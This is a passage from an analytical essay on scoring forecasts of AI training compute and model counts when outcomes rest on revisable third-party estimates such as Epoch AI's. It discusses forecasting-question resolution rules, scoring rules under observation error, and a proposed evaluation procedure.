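The revision makes one of the two forecasts wrong in either case. If the starting value changes by δ orders of magnitude and the forecast covers T years, measured growth changes by −δ/T orders of magnitude a year. Here δ is −0.26, so annual growth measured over two years rises from 4x to 5.4x. Over five years, it would rise only to 4.5x. A level forecast calculated from the old starting value is off by the full 0.26 orders of magnitude, however long the period is.

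In economics, data revisions usually affect growth forecasts less than level forecasts. Croushore and Stark cite a 1996 study by Howrey, who found forecasts of the level of GNP much more sensitive to revisions than forecasts of its growth. Many revisions to national accounts rescale the whole series, which changes every level but cancels out in growth rates because they are ratios of levels. Revisions to AI estimates often affect a single model or one company's chips, so less of the error cancels.

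Long-range cost forecasts also depend on their starting values. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* starts from Minerva, a Google language model whose final training run cost an estimated $3.27 million, and extends the trend at 0.49 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, after 9.9 years. If Minerva's run had cost three times as much, the forecast date would be almost a year earlier at the same growth rate.

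An evaluator can reduce these problems by taking both ends of a growth rate from the same version of the data. Mankiw and Shapiro did this by dividing each estimate by the most up-to-date figure for the previous quarter. A forecasting question about growth should do the same. If the aim is to predict when training runs will pass a fixed regulatory threshold, forecasters should predict the level, and the question should state the starting value they were given.

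### Resolution rules in use

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has the most detailed rule among these compute questions. It asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. "Developer statements will take precedence over third-party estimates", and Epoch AI's estimates come next. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates and developers disclose nothing, the administrators will consult experts or other research organizations. An estimate that Epoch AI grades as speculative counts as much as one it grades as confident.

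The deadline applies to the model's publication date, and the administrators will wait for Epoch AI's estimate if the developer discloses nothing. Waiting is sensible because estimates arrive late, but the rule sets no time limit. Epoch AI might keep estimating other models but never publish a figure for the one that matters, and the fallback does not clearly cover that case. The rule also does not define training compute. A developer could count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European Commission's rule requires, while Epoch AI might leave it out.

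A revised compute estimate for an older model can void the question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative will cancel it if new information shows that a model published before the question opened on 17 September 2025 had already reached 1e27 FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, has an estimated 5e26 FLOP, so doubling that estimate would void the question. Even Epoch AI's highest confidence grade allows for an error that large.

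On Manifold, a site where users write and trade on their own questions, the rules are looser:

| Question | Whose figure counts | What has to happen by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: 1e27 FLOP | The developer's, otherwise Epoch AI's | The developer publishes the model |
| Manifold: a $1 billion training run | The developer's, Epoch AI's or an academic paper's | Someone discloses or reports the cost |
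| Manifold: 1e25 FLOP in China | Any credible media report with a valid calculation | The report appears |

Manifold's billion-dollar question, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced*, and *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* both require the evidence to appear by the deadline. A run that passed the threshold in time would not count if it was reported a month late, so the outcomes depend partly on disclosure.

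Accepting any of several sources has the opposite effect. Suppose a model took 7e26 FLOP and the threshold is 1e27. An estimate that falls within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time has about a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold. If three people make independent estimates of that quality, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 65%, so a rule that accepts any one of them is more likely than not to produce a false yes.

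Another Manifold question asks how much compute went into the first system to reach ASL-3, one of Anthropic's safety levels. It resolves according to "the first credible report". If traders disagree about what is credible, the question's author may settle it with a one-week poll. If they disagree about how to estimate the compute, the author will follow Epoch AI's most recent method at resolution, which forecasters cannot know when they answer.

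The Forecasting Research Institute faces similar choices in scoring its 2022 tournament. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, question 46 concerned spending on compute for "the largest AI experiment", with separate forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. That wording alone doesn't settle whether an experiment is one training run or a whole project. OpenAI's spending on GPT-4 was still unclear when the forecasts closed in October 2022, so participants had to guess the starting value as well as its growth. Epoch AI estimated that spending the following year.

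The Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer expert panel a question about large data centers, using the International Energy Agency's definition, a capacity of 100 megawatts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives the agency's estimate for 2024 as 36 gigawatts and the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 as 92 gigawatts. An expert who reached 92 by expecting growth of about 2.6x would have answered 102 if the 2024 estimate had been 40, so a later revision of that estimate could still distort the score.

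The same panel forecast the best score on a programming benchmark whose problems change over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute said the question would resolve at 33% or higher even if models did worse on later sets. Keeping the highest value makes sense for a score that a model achieved, but it would be a mistake for compute estimates because it would lock in every overestimate, including Gemini Ultra's 9e25.

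A Metaculus question about the cost of the most expensive training run in each of several years opened in June 2023 and runs until the end of 2030 (Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023)). Metaculus has resolved one of the years at $178 million, but outside estimates of training cost are rarely that precise. The 80% range for GPT-4.5, for example, is $200 million to $750 million, so a different but equally reasonable source could have changed the scores considerably.

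The source used to score a forecast can also disappear. In February 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 1e26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, when forecasters put the chance at 90%. It probably did so because President Trump revoked the executive order requiring developers to report such training runs that day. Epoch AI now estimates that Grok 3, released the next month, was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP. If the question's rules had named Epoch AI as a fallback source, Metaculus could have scored the forecasts.

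## Scoring a forecast when the outcome is an estimate

Suppose that when OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, two people had forecast the training compute of the largest model of December 2023, one expecting growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 and the other 5x. Epoch AI calculates that these rates would have given 4e25 and 8e25 FLOP. The largest model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Epoch AI's reported cut in its estimate for that model, from 9e25 to 5e25 FLOP, changes the closer forecast from 5x to 4x.

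| Estimate for Gemini Ultra | Error of the 4x forecast (OOM) | Error of the 5x forecast (OOM) | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9e25 FLOP | 0.35 | 0.05 | 5x |
| 5e25 FLOP | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4x |

The halfway point between the two forecasts on a log scale is 5.7e25 FLOP, and the current estimate is only 12% below it. Even if that estimate had a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, there would be a 43% chance that the true value was above the halfway point, which would make the 5x forecast the better one.

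### Why random errors cancel and bias does not

Write a and b for the logs of two forecasts and x for the log of the estimate. If an evaluator scores by squared log error, the difference between the two scores is

(a − x)² − (b − x)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2x)

Because the x² terms cancel, a random error in the estimate x does not change the expected difference if it averages zero and is unrelated to the forecasts. The expected ranking therefore stays the same.

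Bias doesn't cancel out over many questions. If estimates are too high by β orders of magnitude on average, the expected difference in score changes by −2β(a − b), which favors the higher forecast. In Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation, the imputed values were typically 1.4 times the true values. If Gemini Ultra's true compute was 5e25 FLOP, estimates with that bias would center on 7e25, and the 5x forecast would win on average although the 4x forecast was closer. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the wrong result look more certain.

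Financial economists have a similar problem, because nobody can observe a share price's volatility directly. They often score volatility forecasts against the day's squared return, which is about right on average but very noisy. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which scoring rules still rank forecasts correctly on average. Squared error does, but absolute error and squared error in logs do not. Squared error in logs fails because the squared return is unbiased in its original units, and the log of an unbiased but noisy number is too low on average.

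Logs are probably the right scale for scoring forecasts of training compute. Epoch AI's confidence grades allow for errors of the same factor in either direction, which makes an estimate unbiased in logs but too high on average in FLOP. If the log errors follow a normal distribution, the average ratio of estimate to truth is 1.25 for records accurate within a factor of 3, 2.7 for records accurate within a factor of 10, and about 9 for the least certain grade. Squared error in raw FLOP would therefore favor people who forecast too high.

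A rule that ranks forecasters correctly on average can still rank them wrongly on any one question. Suppose one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by a factor of two. If the estimate is accurate within a factor of 10, the better forecaster gets the better score only 60% of the time. It takes about 44 such questions to raise that to 95%, or about ten if the estimates are accurate within a factor of 3. These results apply when each estimate has its own independent error. Estimates that all depend on the same figure for GPT-4 would give much less information than the same number of independent ones.

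### Forecasts given as distributions

Many forecasters give a range or a probability distribution instead of a single number. These are commonly scored with the log score, which is the negative natural log of the probability density the forecaster gave the outcome, so lower scores are better. But if the outcome is a noisy estimate, this rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

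Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a model's log compute has a standard deviation of 0.30, so that the 90% range extends a factor of about three either way, and that this is exactly as uncertain as the forecaster should be. The tracker's estimate is accurate within a factor of 10, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.61. The estimates then vary around the center of the forecast with a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.61²), or 0.68. The forecaster's 90% range will contain only 53% of the estimates, so a good forecaster will look badly overconfident.

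To correct for this, the evaluator combines the forecast with the error distribution before scoring it, which turns a forecast of the true value into a forecast of the estimate. For normal distributions, this only requires adding the two variances. Here are the expected log scores for the honest forecaster and for one who gives the same central value but a standard deviation of 0.68.

| Stated standard deviation | Scored as stated | Scored after adding the estimate's error |
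|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (honest) | 2.27 | 1.03 |
| 0.68 (padded) | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Without the adjustment, the padded forecast wins easily. With it, the honest one does.

Ferro (2017) studied this problem for weather forecasts in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*. Ordinary scoring rules favor good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth, and the scores also change with the quality of the observations. Adding the observation error to the forecast solves only the first problem. An honest forecaster will still score worse on AI models from secretive developers, because the estimates for those models are less accurate.

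Ferro therefore proposed corrected scores whose average equals the score a forecaster would have received against the truth. For squared log error, the correction subtracts the variance of the estimate's error. If the Gemini Ultra estimate is accurate within a factor of 3, the 4x forecast's corrected score is 0.009 − 0.084, or −0.075. A real squared error can't be negative, so the corrected score is useful only when averaged over many questions. The evaluator also needs to know the error variance, and Epoch AI's three grades are a crude guide to it.

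### Did Claude Opus 4 exceed 1e26 FLOP?

Yes-or-no questions can turn a small uncertainty about compute into a large uncertainty about the outcome. Epoch AI estimated 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, and labeled the figure speculative. A forecaster might have given an 80% chance that the model would exceed 1e26 FLOP.

If the log of the true value is normally distributed around the log of the estimate, the probability that the model passed the threshold is

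p = Φ(log₁₀ 1.5 / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A speculative record has a 90% range of a factor of 31 either way, so σ is 0.91 and p is 0.58. If the range were a factor of 3, σ would be 0.29 and p would be 0.73.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. If the answer is yes with probability p, the forecast's expected score is 0.04p + 0.64(1 − p).

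| Treatment of Claude Opus 4 | Chance it exceeded 1e26 | Score of an 80% forecast | Score of a 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5e26, within a factor of 31 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1.5e26, within a factor of 3 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Range of 5e25 to 2e26 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 7e25, within a factor of 3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Forced yes | – | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Void | – | None | None |

The third row uses the range from Epoch AI's notes on its own estimate. The middle of that range on a log scale is exactly 1e26, which implies even odds of exceeding the threshold, although the recorded value is well above it. The 7e25 in the fourth row is Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series.

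The 80% forecast beats the 50% forecast only if p is above 0.65. Forcing a yes therefore makes the 80% forecast the clear winner, even though its expected score on the speculative grade is worse than the 50% forecast's. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's rule for its 1e27 question would force an answer in such a case, because it doesn't take confidence grades into account. That is defensible if everyone understands that they are forecasting Epoch AI's published figure, not the model's actual compute.

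Expected scores also have a drawback. If the evaluator puts the probability of the outcome at p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term differs between forecasters, so the evaluator is scoring them by how close they came to the evaluator's own probability. Someone who had worked out that Opus 4 took 8e25 FLOP, and who gave a 5% chance of passing the threshold, would score 0.52 if p were 0.58. They would get the credit they deserved only if Anthropic published the number.

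Voiding questions avoids both problems but discards information selectively. If evaluators void every question whose outcome rests on a speculative estimate, most of the remaining questions will concern developers that publish details, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about secretive developers would face no penalty for it.

When the estimate is far from the threshold, it hardly matters whether a forecast gets an expected score or is scored against a forced yes or no. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6e26 FLOP, with its best accuracy label. If we treat that label as an uncertainty of a factor of 3, there is a 99% chance that the model exceeded 1e26. An 80% forecast then has an expected score of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for a forced yes. Expected scores are worth computing only for close cases, where it is best to publish them as provisional alongside the forced result.

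### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

In 2025, two teams forecast how many models would exceed 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and assumed that the sizes of other models relative to it would roughly follow the historical pattern. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead from the total compute available for AI. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

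| Models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median scenario | 10 | 30 | 80 | – |
| Kumar and Manning, median | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 3–11 | 12–38 | 27–81 | 45–148 |

For the end of 2026, Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80 models.

The documented count would have to increase tenfold to match the median projection. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had recorded values above 1e26. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI at 5e26, brings the total to three. Epoch AI's staff may have recorded a few more models between 1e26 and 5e26 since mid-2025, so three is a minimum.

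Whether that makes the projection a failure depends on which models it covered. Epoch AI said it based its counts on notable models whose compute it can estimate. If only those models count, the outcome so far is about three, below even the conservative scenario. But Epoch AI also wrote in the same report that the projections are best understood as covering models that would hypothetically be in the dataset after their release. In that case, a model that passed the threshold counts even if it has no compute estimate, and nobody outside the developers knows the outcome.

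The gap between a forecast and the documented count has two parts:

forecast − documented = (forecast − true) + (true − documented)

The gap between a forecast and a documented count has two parts, forecast error and undisclosed compute. With a forecast of 30 and a documented count of three, the gap is 27. If the true count is 12, forecast error accounts for 18 of the 27 and undisclosed compute for the other nine. If the true count is 25, forecast error accounts for only five.

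Eight models on the mid-2025 list had no estimate. Taking the recorded values at face value, the number of models above 1e26 after Grok 4's release was three if none of the eight exceeded that threshold and 11 if all of them did. By coincidence, Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2025 also runs from three to 11. The data therefore could not have contradicted their forecast at that point, and the gaps that Ritchie describes have since made it even harder to test.

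Epoch AI judged that including models without compute values would make little difference. It projected that 61 of 88 notable models (69%) would have a known value in 2025 and 140 of 155 (90%) in 2030. By late 2026, the actual share was about half. Kumar and Manning warned that their medians were probably too low because Epoch AI's database omits many models far below the frontier, but they did not allow for the database including frontier models without their compute values.

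There is also good evidence of forecast error. Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer reports that developers use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods before they start long runs. It also reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, despite a record amount of pre-training data. Kumar and Manning assumed that the share of compute used for released models would stay constant through 2026. If developers moved compute from final runs to experiments, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025, the forecast would be too high even with full disclosure.

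Some undisclosed runs may be very large, however. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and another model, Spud, each used about 1e27 FLOP, assuming a developer ran 200,000 H100s or the equivalent for three months at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. If that is right, both models belong in the count, and both may have reached the RAND Forecasting Initiative's threshold. But an outside guess like this does not resolve the RAND question while Epoch AI is still publishing estimates.

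The true count at the end of 2026 is therefore probably above three and below 30, and the public evidence doesn't narrow that range much further. Scoring either forecast against the documented count alone would be a mistake.

Recorded values near the threshold also make the count uncertain. The expected number of models above a threshold is the sum of each model's probability of being above it. If Epoch AI's three accuracy labels on the mid-2025 list stand for error ranges of a factor of 3, 10 and 31, the expected number above 1e26 is 4.6 among the 25 models with recorded values, although only two of those values exceed it. That number is probably too high, since those ranges are much too wide for well-documented models such as Llama 3.1-405B. GPT-4.5 is a more convincing example of a model that may be misclassified, because its recorded value of 6.4e25 leaves it out of the count, but the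 estimate from its hardware and training time, about 2.3e26, would put it in.

The count also depends on which releases are treated as one model. In its projection, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3. If xAI built Grok 4 on the same base model as Grok 3, the documented count under that rule is two.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with a median of 14 to 16. Regulators might prefer such a moving threshold because the number of models it covers stays stable, but forecasts that use it are harder to score because the threshold is itself an estimate. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, the largest recorded run was Grok 3's, which put the threshold at 4.6e25 FLOP. Sonnet 4 was above it, at a recorded 5.0e25 FLOP, but would fall below it if the Grok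 3 estimate were raised by 10%, even if Sonnet 4's own estimate stayed the same.

Both teams checked their methods on past data. Epoch AI predicted the number of new models in 2024 from data up to 2022 and was off by an average of five models across four thresholds. When the forecast started from 2019 instead, the average error was 8.5 models. All of Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for 2020 to 2023 contained the recorded counts, but the two researchers had set several of the method's parameters using those same years. Both checks took place while outsiders could still estimate most of the largest models, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the methods are under the secrecy that followed.

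Developers could settle the counts by saying only whether each model qualifies, without publishing exact figures. They may not do so soon. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training compute is among the topics on which developers are most opaque, and market forces alone are not expected to improve transparency on many of these topics.

### A scoring procedure

An evaluator can't remove these uncertainties but can keep them from deciding the result unnoticed. For a question about AI inputs, the following steps would do most of the work:

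1. Save the complete data file when the question opens, when it closes and on each scoring date. The field list in DataHub's copy of the Epoch AI database includes the time of each record's last change, but a timestamp doesn't reveal the earlier value.
2. Fix the definition before anyone answers. It should cover what counts as training compute, whether models with a shared base count separately, and what happens to models that have no estimate.
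3. Score numerical forecasts in logs, and add the estimate's error to any forecast given as a distribution. The same field list has lower and upper bounds for training compute. Where staff have filled them in, they are a better guide to a model's error than its confidence grade. For close threshold questions, report the expected score next to the forced one.
4. For counts, give the lowest and highest totals that the missing values allow, and score the forecast against both.
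5. Repeat the scoring with every saved version and with any credible independent estimate. It is also worth repeating it with all the estimates from one method raised or lowered together.
6. Call a ranking settled only if the same forecaster wins each time. Otherwise publish the scores and leave the ranking open.

By this standard, it is still unclear whether 4x or 5x growth was the better forecast, because each is closer to a different estimate for Gemini Ultra. But both were clearly more accurate than OpenAI's 2018 trend, which would have given about 1.7e27 FLOP. That trend would have been closer than the 5x forecast only if Gemini Ultra had used more than 3.7e26 FLOP, over seven times the current estimate.
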